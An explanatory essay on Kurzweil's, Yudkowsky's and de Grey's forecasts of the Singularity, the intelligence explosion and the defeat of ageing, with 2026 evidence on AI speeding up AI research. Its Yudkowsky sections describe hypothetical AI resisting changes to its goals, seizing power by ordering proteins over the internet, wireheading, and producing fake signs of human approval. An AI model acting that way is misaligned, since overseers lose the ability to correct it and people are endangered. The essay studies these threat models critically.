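Kurzweil's most quoted claim is that people will make about 20,000 years of progress in the 21st century, measured at the rate of the year 2000. He assumed that the rate doubles every decade, so people would make two years' worth of progress in 2010, four in 2020 and 1,024 in 2100.

The total depends on which rate is used for each decade. Using the rate at the end of each decade gives 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024), or 20,460 years of progress. Using the rate at the start gives 10 × (1 + 2 + … + 512), or 10,230 years. A smoothly rising rate gives about 14,760 years.

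| Rate used | 20th century | 2000 to 2025 | 21st century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening rate of each decade | 10 years | 50 years | 10,230 years |
| Smoothly rising rate | 14 years | 67 years | 14,760 years |
| Closing rate of each decade | 20 years | 100 years | 20,460 years |
| Kurzweil's figures | 20 to 25 years | 100 years | about 20,000 years |

His figures match the closing rate, the most generous of the three, but he did not use it consistently. He also wrote that the next twenty years' worth of progress would take until 2014, while using the closing rate gives 2010. He described the total as "on the order of" 20,000, and it should not be read more precisely than that. The doubling time affects the total even more than the method of counting. If the rate doubles every twelve years instead of every ten, the smooth total falls to about 5,600. If it doubles every eight, the total is about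 67,000.

The meaning of a "year of progress" is also unclear. Kurzweil measured the pace of progress by the time between milestones such as the origin of life, the Cambrian explosion, writing, printing and the personal computer. He plotted each gap against how long ago the event happened, with powers of ten on both axes, and got a nearly straight line.

Critics objected that such a line can come from the choice of milestones. A historian who picked one event from a billion years ago, one from 100 million years ago, one from 10 million, and so on down to ten years would get a perfect line, because each gap is 90 per cent of the time back to the earlier event. The line would show only that the chosen events are spaced further apart the older they are.

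Kurzweil answered the charge that he picked events to suit himself by plotting fifteen lists compiled by others, which he said gave the same result. His sources included the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the astronomer Carl Sagan. He also used work by the physicist Theodore Modis, who had reduced 203 events from thirteen lists to 28 clusters. This is a good answer, but it does not remove the bias toward recent events, because everyone who compiles such a list knows the recent past in more detail. Modis did not share Kurzweil's conclusion. He fitted an S-curve to his milestones and inferred that the pace of change was near its peak.

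### How he reached 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil predicted when AI would reach human level by estimating how much computing the brain does. In 2001 he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. In 2005 he estimated that simulating what each brain region does would take 10¹⁶ calculations per second, and that simulating every neuron in detail would take 10¹⁹. From his fitted curve, he projected that supercomputers would reach 10¹⁶ by 2010 and that $1,000 would buy as much computing by about 2023. He expected good software models of human intelligence in the mid-2020s. By 2029, he predicted, a computer would pass the Turing test, in which judges question a hidden correspondent and try to tell whether it is a person or a machine. He bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor $20,000 that a computer would pass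 by then.

The year 2045 came from another calculation. Kurzweil assumed that people would spend a trillion dollars a year on computing in the mid-2040s and that $1,000 would buy 10²⁶ calculations per second, his estimate for all human brains combined. The machines bought in one year would then have a billion times that capacity. But in his own appendix, $1,000 doesn't buy that much until about 2049, and his fitted curve gives a ratio of about 24 million for 2045.

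Kurzweil's choice of a billion times human capacity as the threshold for the Singularity is odder than the arithmetic. In *So what is the singularity?*, he described the Singularity as the point when machines improve themselves too fast for unenhanced people to follow. The research group AI Impacts wrote in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* that it could not see why this would happen at that threshold, or why the changes he forecast for the early 2030s would not already be disruptive enough to count.

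The most common objection to both dates was that Kurzweil mistook computing power for intelligence. He agreed that hardware was necessary but not sufficient, and wrote that without the right software a fast machine is only a fast calculator. He expected to get the software by copying the brain. Scanners were improving exponentially, and researchers had already built working models of some brain regions, including part of the auditory system. He also argued that the brain's design cannot be very complicated, because the genome that specifies it would compress to less than 100 million bytes, about the size of Microsoft Word.

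The point about the genome is weaker than it looks, because a genome produces a brain only inside a living cell, through years of growth and learning, and anyone who wants to copy the result has to understand those processes too. Kurzweil's curve also can't be used to predict how long software will take if it depends on ideas nobody has had yet. Errors about hardware matter less. If the brain needs a thousand times more computing than he thought, the curve implies a delay of about nine years, and even a factor of a billion adds only about 24. To show that software improves as well, he used three data points from his own industry, the price and vocabulary of speech-recognition programs in 1985, 1995 and 2000.

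### Living long enough to live forever

Kurzweil was born in 1948, so he would be 81 in 2029 and 97 in 2045. He wrote a book on avoiding heart disease in 1992. In 2004 he and the physician Terry Grossman published *Fantastic Voyage: Live Long Enough to Live Forever*. They planned a series of "bridges", each of which had to keep a person alive only until the next was ready.

People would begin with diet, exercise, medical tests and supplements, which were already available. Kurzweil said that in 2005 he was taking 250 pills a day and having several intravenous treatments a week. One man's regimen cannot show whether any of this slows ageing, but the plan required only a few extra decades of life.

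Biotechnology would take over from there. In *celebrating*, Kurzweil (2020) reissued a talk he gave at 53, in which he imagined turning his own skin cells into young heart cells and sending them through his bloodstream to the heart. With a small dose each day, he would have an almost entirely young heart after a year. He expected that by about 2011, such treatments would add more than a year to life expectancy every year, so people's remaining life expectancy would grow as they aged. He said, "Our generation is right on the edge".

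Kurzweil expected nanotechnology and machine intelligence to finish what biotechnology began. Robots the size of blood cells would repair any remaining effects of ageing and link the brain to computers. Eventually people could copy their minds and move them to new hardware, as they do with old computer files. Kurzweil openly acknowledged that a copy might not be the same person. He wrote that if someone copied his brain while he slept, he would not agree to let them dispose of the original. Replacing the brain a little at a time seems harmless, yet it has the same result. He pointed out that the body constantly replaces its own matter anyway, and left the question open.

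Kurzweil saw ending ageing and reaching the Singularity as compatible goals. He thought biology was becoming an information technology, so progress along the same curve would bring both longer lives and smarter machines, and the machines would finish the work medicine had begun. He also broadened the term "Singularitarian". Yudkowsky had reserved it for activists, but Kurzweil used it for anyone who understands the Singularity and has thought about what it means for their own life, which could include people whose only response was to look after their health.

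This harmony depends on the timetable, which Aubrey de Grey doubted, although he too hoped to outrun ageing. If biotechnology arrives twenty years late, the plan fails for people of Kurzweil's age, however well AI does. The harmony also depends on the machines being friendly. Kurzweil took some dangers seriously, especially self-replicating nanotechnology and engineered diseases, and he wanted researchers to give up the riskiest designs. But he expected people who stayed unenhanced to see superhuman intelligences as devoted servants. In 2001 he called the Singularity "the goal of our civilization".

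### The dates in late 2026

Kurzweil has long kept to his forecast of 2029. In a talk transcribed in *Ray Kurzweil*, a page of updates on his work, he said he first made it in 1999. According to the publisher's summary of his sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), AI will pass human level by the end of the decade, and people will connect their brains to AI by 2045. PC Gamer's *Google's AI visionary says we'll expand intelligence a millionfold by 2045* reported that, in an interview about the book, he stood by his 2005 predictions.

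By November 2026, some forecasters thought 2029 was too late. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted that in 2027 AI would probably become good enough that a company would prefer it, working alone, to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, which goes well beyond the human-level machine that Kurzweil predicted for 2029.

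Their main evidence was an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI itself caused perhaps 80 per cent of the speed-up. This is the feedback Kurzweil described, in one industry. The forecasts assume no deliberate slowdown, and they are not stable. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had reported that the forecasters' dates had hardly moved. Unlike Kurzweil, the forecasters called for a pause or a much slower pace, because they thought companies were not on track to make such systems safe.

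If human-level AI arrives by 2029, Kurzweil will have been right about the date but largely wrong about how it would be achieved. In the Big Think interview *Ray Kurzweil Explains the Coming Singularity*, he tied 2029 to finishing the reverse engineering of the brain, whereas the AI systems of the 2020s learned mostly from text. In 2001 he had also written that computers would learn to read in the 2010s and could then work through all the world's literature, but he considered brain scanning the more compelling approach.

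His other forecasts had mixed results.

| Forecast | His date | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A supercomputer reaches 10¹⁶ calculations per second | 2010 | Japan's K computer did so in 2011 |
| $1,000 buys 10¹⁶ calculations per second | About 2023 | Graphics cards at that price fell well short in 2023 |
| Scientists understand in detail how every brain region works | About 2025 | Not achieved |
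| Life expectancy rises by more than a year per year | About 2011 | US life expectancy rose by about two years in the whole decade |
| Drugs let people eat freely without gaining weight | 2010 to 2015 | Effective drugs came later and work mainly by reducing appetite |
| Nanotechnology devices make almost any product from cheap materials | The 2020s | Not achieved |

He was also wrong about the stock market. In January 2001 he argued that the growth of the 1990s was not a bubble and that share prices ought to triple. US shares fell for most of the next two years, and in 2005 he wrote about the "Internet bubble".

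Kurzweil's best forecasts were about computing, where he had a century of measurements. He was relying on his forecasts for the body and for nanotechnology to stay alive until 2045, but he had much less data for them.

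## The Singularity Institute's view: an intelligence explosion must be made safe

Kurzweil's Singularity didn't depend on any particular inventor, because thousands of companies would push technology up the same curve, and if one failed, another would take its place. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute thought almost everything would depend on one machine. He argued that an AI able to improve itself could soon far surpass human intelligence, and that its goals at that point would decide what happened to everybody. He used "Singularity" to mean this intelligence explosion. He later wrote that this kind of Singularity has little to do with Moore's law, although his first argument for it relied almost entirely on Moore's law.

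### Two years, one year, six months

By November 1996, when he was 17, Yudkowsky had put an essay called "Staring into the Singularity" on the web. Papworth (2005), in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*, copied out its opening as it stood nine years later. Yudkowsky started from the rule that computing speed doubles every two years, and pointed out that these are two years of work by researchers. If the researchers are AIs running on the computers, each doubling lets them do the same work in half the time. The first doubling after AIs match humans takes two years, the next takes one, and the one after that takes six months:

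2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2/(1 − ½) = 4

Infinitely many doublings would fit into four years, though physical limits would end the series at some late point. The first ten doublings, which make the researchers 1,024 times faster, take all but a day and a half of the four years.

Robin Hanson had already objected on the Extropians' list that each gain in intelligence might be so much harder than the last that even smarter beings would take longer to achieve it. On 16 November 1996, Yudkowsky answered with the calculation, which he said did not require anyone to get smarter: "all you need is recursive Moore's Law". Hanson replied the next day that computer power is not smartness, and that Yudkowsky had not shown why a doubling should always take two years of the researchers' own time. Another member, Eugene Leitl, doubted the doubling rule itself, because he thought that hardware advanced in jumps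 and that memory was hardly getting faster at all.

Simple algebra shows how much Hanson's second point matters. Suppose each doubling takes *r* times as much work as the one before and makes research *s* times faster. Each interval is then *r*/*s* times the last, and the total is 2/(1 − *r*/*s*) years, provided *r* is smaller than *s*. Yudkowsky's sum is the case where *r* is 1 and *s* is 2. But *s* falls below 2 if researchers also have to wait for chip factories and experiments, which faster thinking doesn't speed up. If thinking and experiments matter equally, then under a common assumption in economics the pace of research rises with the square root of thinking speed, so *s* is about 1.41.

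| Assumption | Successive intervals, in years | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's sum | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 | Explosion after 4 years |
| Each doubling takes 1.5 times as much work as the last | 2, 1.5, 1.13, 0.84 | Explosion after 8 years |
| Experiments matter as much as thinking | 2, 1.41, 1, 0.71 | Explosion after 6.8 years |
| Both of these changes | 2, 2.12, 2.25, 2.39 | No explosion, and progress slows |
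| Each doubling takes twice as much work as the last | 2, 2, 2, 2 | Steady exponential growth |

If each doubling takes 1.5 times as much work as the last, or if experiments are slow, the explosion is only delayed, but the two together would prevent it. If each doubling takes twice as much work as the last, that alone would prevent it. The calculation also assumes that someone has already written an AI as good as a human researcher, which faster hardware does not guarantee. In *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion*, a participant in Hanson's 1998 debate on Vinge objected that economic progress had sped up greatly over the past hundred thousand years, although the "processors" responsible, human brains, had not become any faster.

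Yudkowsky did not take the sum literally. In *Nanotechnology*, a letter to a technologist whom *Fortune* had interviewed, he called such arguments "totally implausible" (Yudkowsky, 1996). He thought they were too optimistic because a dish of bacteria does not outweigh the world after four days of doubling, and too pessimistic because bacteria can't think.

The same letter helps to check a list of failed predictions drawn up by Émile Torres, a philosopher and hostile critic of the movement. Torres (2025), in *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, wrote that in 1996 Yudkowsky predicted the Singularity for 2021 and quickly changed the date to 2025. Yudkowsky did give both years, but they look like two parts of one forecast. In the letter he put the brain at 10¹⁷ operations per second and computers at 10¹², a gap of about 16.6 doublings. At eighteen months per doubling,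 computers would catch up in late 2021. The shrinking doubling times after that would add up to three years, which gives late 2024, and he wrote "approximately 2025". In the essay, 2021 is when "the numbers match". That date comes from the text Papworth copied, and Yudkowsky (2001), in *Staring into the Singularity 1.2.5*, had revised the essay since 1996, so the original may have had a different date.

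Torres also reports that Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology to kill everyone by 2010, and that in the early 2000s he expected his institute to build a superintelligence "probably around 2008 or 2010".

### Seed AI

The Singularity Institute's later case relied much less on speed. The Institute set out to build a "seed AI", Yudkowsky's name for a program designed to understand and rewrite its own code. A seed AI need not start out as clever as a person, but it has to be good enough at programming to make one useful change to itself. The improved version then looks for the next change.

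Yudkowsky thought each improvement might speed up the next because a seed AI could apply what it learned about thinking to its own program. People have accumulated knowledge, tools and institutions for thousands of years, but their brains have stayed much the same. A psychologist who discovers how memory works cannot rewire her own. A seed AI could also copy itself onto more computers. In 2008 Yudkowsky added that nothing in physics rules out a mind a million times faster than the brain, whose neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second. Such a mind would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds.

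None of this shows that the loop runs away. Yudkowsky made the comparison with a nuclear chain reaction partly to warn about how a runaway would look from outside. In 1942 Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago spent weeks stacking uranium and graphite without any dramatic effect. Then one more layer let each neutron give rise to 1.0006 others on average instead of slightly fewer than one, and the reaction began to double every two minutes. An AI project might likewise seem harmless until a small change took it past its threshold. But Fermi had measured the reaction as the pile grew and knew in advance which layer would make it self-sustaining, whereas nobody has an equation like his for intelligence.

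The plan also assumed that an AI could understand its own design. Yudkowsky imagined a program whose parts were written deliberately by programmers. If a mind is instead too tangled for anyone to understand, as neuroscientists find the brain to be, it may be intelligent and still have little idea how to improve itself.

### Why the first one might decide the future

If an AI goes from roughly human ability to something far beyond it in a few weeks, a rival project that is six months behind has no time to catch up. Yudkowsky thought this lead in intelligence would quickly become a lead in power. In 2008 he described how an AI with only an internet connection might gain such power. It would work out how proteins fold, email DNA sequences to commercial laboratories, and persuade or pay someone to mix the proteins that arrive by post. The mixture would form a primitive nanomachine, which would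 build better ones, and the AI would no longer need people to do physical work for it.

He also thought such an AI would resist changes to its goals, because after a change it would no longer pursue the original ones. So the first AI to pull ahead could determine the course of the future, for good or ill, and its makers would not get a second attempt.

The protein story depends on Drexler's nanotechnology, which nobody has built. It also assumes that an AI could succeed with very few laboratory tests. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved the problem of predicting a protein's shape, but this did not lead to nanomachines. Yudkowsky offered the story only as one example, and argued that a far greater intelligence would find a route he had not thought of. That may be true, but it makes the claim very hard to test.

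### Why kindness would not come by default

People tend to imagine an AI with a human character. *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), a short introduction that Kurzweil republished on his website, begins by distinguishing human minds from "minds in general", then discusses the evil machines of *The Matrix* and *The Terminator*. Yudkowsky thought that an AI would not rebel out of resentment or be kind out of gratitude, because evolution gave people those feelings and an AI would have neither unless somebody put it there.

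An AI could therefore be extremely good at reaching its goals without caring about people at all. Almost any large goal takes matter and energy, and people depend on both. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that the AI need not hate you, but "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else".

Yudkowsky argued that an AI trained to pursue a kind goal might learn a different one. Bill Hibbard, who later criticised the first Summit, had proposed in 2001 that AIs should learn to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and gestures, and then learn to act so as to produce it. Yudkowsky objected that a powerful AI trained on pictures of smiles might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiling faces. He compared this with a story about an army that trained a neural network to spot hidden tanks. The network did very well on the photographs, but it had learned to recognise the weather,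 because the pictures with tanks came from cloudy days and the others from sunny ones. Yudkowsky later conceded that the story might be a legend, as he could find no first-hand report.

Hibbard replied that the comparison does not apply to reinforcement learning in general, where a system learns from the results of its actions. He had also replaced his proposal in 2004 with one in which people's expressions of agreement keep correcting the AI's idea of happiness, which guides its actions. This answers the objection about smiling faces as long as people can still tell the AI that it has gone wrong. Yudkowsky was worried about an AI powerful enough to ignore them or to produce the signs of agreement itself.

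### From hurrying to holding back

Yudkowsky did not start out with these fears. In "Staring into the Singularity", he gave the date of 2021 and wrote that he would "like to do it sooner". He was angry that about 150,000 people die every day, and he thought a superintelligence could stop it. He also feared that someone would build nanotechnological weapons first. He did not think a superintelligence needed careful instructions, because he expected a much smarter mind to know much better what was right. He reasoned that a superintelligence would find the real moral truth if there was one, and that nothing would be lost by trying if there was none. The second part of this argument is a mistake, because people would lose everything they care about even if there were no moral truth.

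He began to correct this almost by accident. In September 2000 he paused work on a long paper about how to program a superhuman AI so he could write a small supplement on keeping one friendly. Eight months later, Yudkowsky (2001) announced in *"Friendly AI" appears at last!* that the supplement had reached 740 kilobytes, more than twice the length of the rest of the paper. It became a separate, book-length document.

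*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) set out a design for a benevolent AI's goals. The AI would treat its programmers' statements about its goals as evidence of what they meant, not as final orders, and so would look for and repair mistakes in its code. Yudkowsky also tried to guard against several ways a goal can go wrong, including "wireheading", in which an AI tampers with its own measure of success instead of doing its job, and a "subgoal stomp", in which something the AI wanted only as a means replaces the end it was meant to serve. "Ethical injunctions" were rules that the AI would keep even when its own reasoning seemed to justify an exception, in case that reasoning was wrong.

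Yudkowsky was still hopeful when he wrote this document. He expected the programmers to make some mistakes and the AI to help correct them, which works only if the part of the AI that accepts correction is right from the start. By about 2003 he had decided that he did not understand the problem well enough to build anything, and he now treats whatever he wrote in 2002 or earlier as obsolete. In a series of autobiographical posts on *Overcoming Bias* in 2008, he wrote that his younger self had found clever reasons why he did not have to solve the hard part. He concluded that his early project could have destroyed the world if it had worked, and that his good intentions would not have prevented this.

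*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed a goal for AI that would not depend on the programmers' own morals. The AI should work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. Suppose Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who knows this and wants to help Fred would give him box B. The AI would act only where people's improved wishes agree. People might not agree on much, however well informed and thoughtful they became. Much also depends on how the AI improves their wishes, since different methods could give different answers.

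Yudkowsky complained that readers argued about this goal because it was the easiest part to argue about. He compared describing the goal to explaining why you want to fly to London, and the hard problem to building the Boeing 747. Nobody knew how to specify any goal so that it would stay the same while an AI rewrote itself thousands of times.

In 2008 Yudkowsky contributed two chapters to *Global Catastrophic Risks*, an academic collection that Bostrom edited with the astronomer Milan Ćirković. One described the mental habits that lead people to misjudge large dangers. The other, on AI, distinguished two kinds of failure, either of which could occur without the other. In a technical failure, the AI does not do what its builders intended. In a philosophical failure, the AI does what they intended, but they intended the wrong thing.

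By then Yudkowsky had almost reversed his practical advice. He had once wanted to hurry the Singularity along, but now he wanted people to solve the theory of Friendly AI before anyone built a self-improving machine. He still hated death, as his essay on losing his brother in 2004 shows, but he thought a Singularity brought about carelessly would kill everyone instead of saving them. MIRI has since gone further and wants to halt the building of superintelligence.

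### Hanson's objection

Yudkowsky's fear depends on a single project pulling far ahead of everyone else. In late 2008 he and Hanson argued about this for weeks on *Overcoming Bias*, and MIRI later published the exchange as a book.

In that exchange, Hanson asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool, whose tools are good at improving one another. The company tells investors that it will soon outgrow the rest of the world economy. Most investors would not believe it. Other companies have good tools too, and they copy each other's ideas. UberTool also has to buy most of what it uses from outsiders, who improve their own products at their own pace. Hanson gave the real example of Douglas Engelbart, who in the 1960s set out to build computer tools that would help people build better tools. Engelbart's group pioneered much of modern computing, but the benefits spread to everyone and his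 group did not take over the world.

Hanson accepted that growth could speed up sharply. He estimated that the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years when people hunted and gathered, every 900 years when they farmed, and every 15 years after the industrial revolution. Another jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to weeks or months. He thought AI might well cause such a jump, most likely through uploading. But many people and places had shared in the growth from each earlier jump, and he saw no good reason to expect a single small team to capture the growth from the next one.

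Yudkowsky answered that all of Hanson's figures come from a world in which the human brain stayed the same, so a forecaster cannot safely extend them past the point where brains start to change. Chimpanzees have brains about a third the size of ours and built on a very similar plan, yet they took no part in the industrial revolution. He also thought AI projects would find it hard to trade improvements, because a part designed for one AI would not fit into another, whereas one AI could use an improvement everywhere at once.

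Yudkowsky conceded more about hardware than he had in 1996. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, a post in the debate, he asked what would happen if Intel's engineers got computers from ten years in the future. He did not think they would design chips ten times faster, because people still did most of the thinking. He thought the feedback loop between chips and their designers would become strong only when the designers themselves ran on the chips, and he expected it then either to fizzle out or to explode. Steady growth would require each improvement to get harder at exactly the right rate, which he thought would be an unlikely coincidence.

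Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed most deeply about what intelligence is. Yudkowsky thought a few deep insights into the design of minds might be enough, so one team could find them. Hanson thought a capable mind consists mostly of a vast store of particular knowledge, which many people would have to gather and share. Neither changed his mind, and in a later technical report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky restated the issue as a question about returns. He asked how much extra thinking a mind gains when it uses its thinking to become smarter, and called this an open problem.

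Computer chess provides partial evidence on whether returns diminish, but the result depends on how skill is measured. According to a post for Princeton's CITP, a centre for technology policy, chess programs' ratings rose in a nearly straight line for more than thirty years, while computers and algorithms both improved exponentially. This suggests sharply falling returns when skill is measured by rating. But each extra 100 rating points multiplies the odds of winning by about 1.8, so the same programs improved exponentially when measured by those odds.

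### The feedback loop in 2026

For most of its history, the debate about an intelligence explosion concerned machines that did not exist. By 2026, AI companies were using AI to help build its successors, so researchers could measure how much it contributed to that work.

The most detailed evidence is in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the source of the estimate that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reported that METR's team spent 11 weeks on the assessment and interviewed about 15 employees. The team was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how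 METR analysed the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Outsiders could have missed the change. On Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities, the best public models improved by a steady 14 points a year from September 2024. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, pointed out that the acceleration becomes clear only when unreleased models are counted. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, the current name for the loop that Yudkowsky described.)

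A doubled pace shows that the feedback is real, but not that it will run away. In the chain-reaction formula, where each improvement leads to *k* others, progress settles at 1/(1 − *k*) times its old rate as long as *k* is below 1. With a *k* of one half, the pace would double and then level off at that rate. Five weeks before METR's report, Naam (2026) estimated in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, which corresponds to a *k* between 0.1 and 0.2. METR's central estimate suggests that this is too low but does not show that *k* has reached 1, though *k* may still be rising as the models improve.

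In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimated how much faster researchers' work must be going if the pace of AI progress has doubled. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. Progress in AI comes partly from better methods and partly from more computing power, so if only the methods have sped up, they must be improving two to three times as fast as before. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the work must have sped up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. She raised her estimate to about ten because ideas get harder to find once the easy ones are used up. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about twelve.

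Her calculation includes both obstacles in the table above, slow experiments and harder problems, and the AI's help had outweighed them so far. The calculation also implies that this help has to keep growing just to hold progress at its new pace. She wrote that if each speedup instead leads to further speedups, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

The second set of figures comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). In October the company's AI agents completed 46 per cent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, twice the share in March. Their abilities were very uneven. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that they succeeded at 79 per cent of jobs monitoring a training run but failed at 75 per cent of jobs writing the code that runs finished models. When one stage of a job goes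 much faster and another does not, the slow stage takes up most of the time. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) gave the same reason for expecting overall progress to lag behind such figures, and added that people still set the research priorities and decided which systems to deploy.

Hanson and Yudkowsky could each find support here. The loop depends on large companies that buy chips from a worldwide industry, and several of them are closely matched, much as Hanson expected. The systems are also not seed AIs in the original sense, since they learned from a vast amount of human writing and help to train their successors instead of rewriting their own code. But Hanson's argument depends on knowledge spreading, and the companies keep their best models to themselves for a time. Anthropic also said it redacted METR's evidence because the details could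 speed up its competitors.

People outside the old institute's circle now also make the case for safety. Fortune (2026) reported that many AI safety experts fear recursive self-improvement because work on making AI follow human values may not keep up with AI's other abilities. Anthropic, a company engaged in this work, wrote in *When AI builds itself* that AI able to build its own successors could bring enormous benefits but might also make people more likely to lose control.

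## The life-extension view: ageing can be defeated without a Singularity

Kurzweil and Yudkowsky both expected superhuman machines to end ageing. Other transhumanists thought human researchers could do it with medicine, and for them this was the main goal. Their best-known spokesman was Aubrey de Grey, an English computer scientist who took up biology in the 1990s after marrying a geneticist. In 2005 he still earned his living maintaining the computers of a genetics laboratory at Cambridge, and he had never worked at a laboratory bench.

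De Grey attributed about 100,000 deaths a day, two thirds of the total, to ageing because they come from causes that almost never kill the young. *Modest and dramatic human life extension* (De Grey, 2006) argues that saving a life and extending one are the same thing. De Grey challenged people who worried about a world without ageing to show that their concerns could justify 100,000 deaths a day.

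Aubrey de Grey set up the Methuselah Foundation with the entrepreneur David Gobel. Its M-Prize rewarded scientists who slowed or reversed ageing in mice, and Live Science put the money on offer in 2006 at $3.5 million. The Immortality Institute, an online forum founded in 2002, brought together people who wanted to abolish involuntary death. Its chair, Bruce Klein, spent months travelling around the United States filming life-extension advocates and collected more than a hundred hours of tape. *A Conversation With Bruce J. Klein*, on the blog Fight Aging!, focused more on the contacts Klein was making than on the film. It described the science as "just" details, money and work, and publicity as the real obstacle. Two years into the M-Prize's growth, the blog's *The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th* expressed a wish that the life-extension cause had a few more organisations like the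 Singularity Institute.

### Ageing as damage

De Grey saw three ways to fight ageing. One was to attack a single root cause, for example with antioxidants, but he thought ageing had too many causes for that. Another was to imitate the effects of a very sparse diet, which lengthens the lives of many laboratory animals. Most of his colleagues who wanted to treat ageing preferred this approach. He objected that the diet adds roughly six months to a year of life in every species studied, which is a lot for a mouse but very little for a person.

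De Grey preferred to repair the body. Metabolism damages it slowly from the start of life, yet people stay healthy until about middle age. He inferred that the body can tolerate damage up to some threshold. If doctors removed enough damage every few decades, their patients would stay below that threshold, and nobody would need to understand or alter metabolism. He compared this to maintaining a vintage car. Kurzweil's pills could at best slow the damage, whereas repair would also help people who were already old.

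De Grey called his programme Strategies for Engineered Negligible Senescence (SENS). Biologists call ageing "senescence", and it is "negligible" when nobody can detect it. He first listed nine kinds of damage and later cut the list to seven, according to *SENS vs. the hallmarks of aging* (García-Barranquero and Pérez-González, 2025).

| Kind of damage | Example of the harm | De Grey's proposed repair |
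|---|---|---|
| Lost cells | The heart and brain cannot replace cells that die | Stem cells and growth factors |
| Unwanted cells | Worn-out cells collect in the joints | Make them destroy themselves, or train the immune system to kill them |
| Mutations in chromosomes | Cancer | Delete the genes that let cells rebuild the tips of their chromosomes, so that tumours cannot keep growing |
| Mutations in mitochondria, which supply the cell's energy | Cells work less well | Put copies of 13 mitochondrial genes in the cell nucleus, where they are safer |
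| Junk inside cells | Hardened arteries | Add enzymes from soil bacteria that can digest it |
| Junk outside cells | The amyloid found in Alzheimer's disease | A vaccine that prompts immune cells to eat it |
| Cross-links between proteins | Stiff arteries and high blood pressure | Drugs that cut the links |

De Grey argued that the list of kinds of damage was complete because biologists had found no new kind in about twenty years. This is suggestive, but studying people who die at 85 can reveal only the damage that matters by that age. De Grey expected new kinds to appear once people lived longer, but he thought medicine would have time to deal with them.

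### Longevity escape velocity

De Grey expected the first, imperfect repairs to add only about 30 healthy years. He still thought many people alive in the 2000s could live to 1,000, because medicine could reach longevity escape velocity, the point at which it adds to remaining life expectancy at least as fast as time passes.

In *Escape Velocity*, de Grey (2004) used death rates to work out the required pace of medical progress. At the ages when most people die, the chance of dying within the year rises by about 10 per cent with each birthday. Medical progress was lowering the risk at any given age by perhaps 2 per cent a year, so each person's risk still rose by about 8 per cent a year. Progress would have to be about five times faster, lowering the risk by 10 per cent a year, to cancel out the effect of ageing. The same ratio appears in life expectancy, which was rising by about one year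 every five years and would have to rise by one year every year.

Stopping the rise in the risk of death would not be enough for people to reach 1,000. A person whose risk stayed at 1 per cent a year, which is typical at about 60, would live another 100 years on average. To live another 1,000 years on average, they would need a risk of about 0.1 per cent a year, similar to that of a young American adult. De Grey's patients would therefore have to become biologically young again and stay that way.

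In his 2007 book *Ending Aging*, part of which Edge published online as *Bootstrapping Our Way to an Ageless Future*, Aubrey de Grey explained how ageing could be defeated. Suppose a woman of 60 has a treatment that removes 25 years' worth of damage. The remaining 35 years' worth is of kinds the treatment cannot repair. She then ages normally, and after 25 years she has as much damage as she had before the treatment.

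She is now 85, and her untreatable damage has grown from 35 years' worth to about 50, so the same treatment would give her only ten more years, and the one after that only four. But researchers have had 25 years to improve the treatment. The table assumes that every 40 years they halve the share of damage it cannot remove, and that she returns for treatment whenever her damage is back to 60 years' worth.

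| Visit | Her age, same treatment | Years' worth of damage left | Her age, improving treatment | Years' worth of damage left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60 | 35 | 60 | 35 |
| Second | 85 | 50 | 85 | 32 |
| Third | 95 | 56 | 113 | 26 |
| Fourth | 100 | 58 | 147 | 19 |

If the treatment never improves, her visits get closer together until, at about 103, it can no longer bring her biological age below 60. She gets biologically younger at each visit if the treatments keep improving.

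De Grey estimated that the untreatable share of damage must at first halve roughly every 40 years, and simple algebra gives almost the same figure. The woman's untreatable damage is that share multiplied by her age. To stop the damage growing, the share has to shrink as fast as her age rises, which at 60 is by one part in 60 each year. At that rate, it halves in about 42 years. The task gets easier as she gets older, and at 100 the share only needs to halve every 69 years.

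If a treatment gives a two-year-old mouse two extra years, researchers have only those two years to find a better treatment, and the mouse will probably die before they find one.

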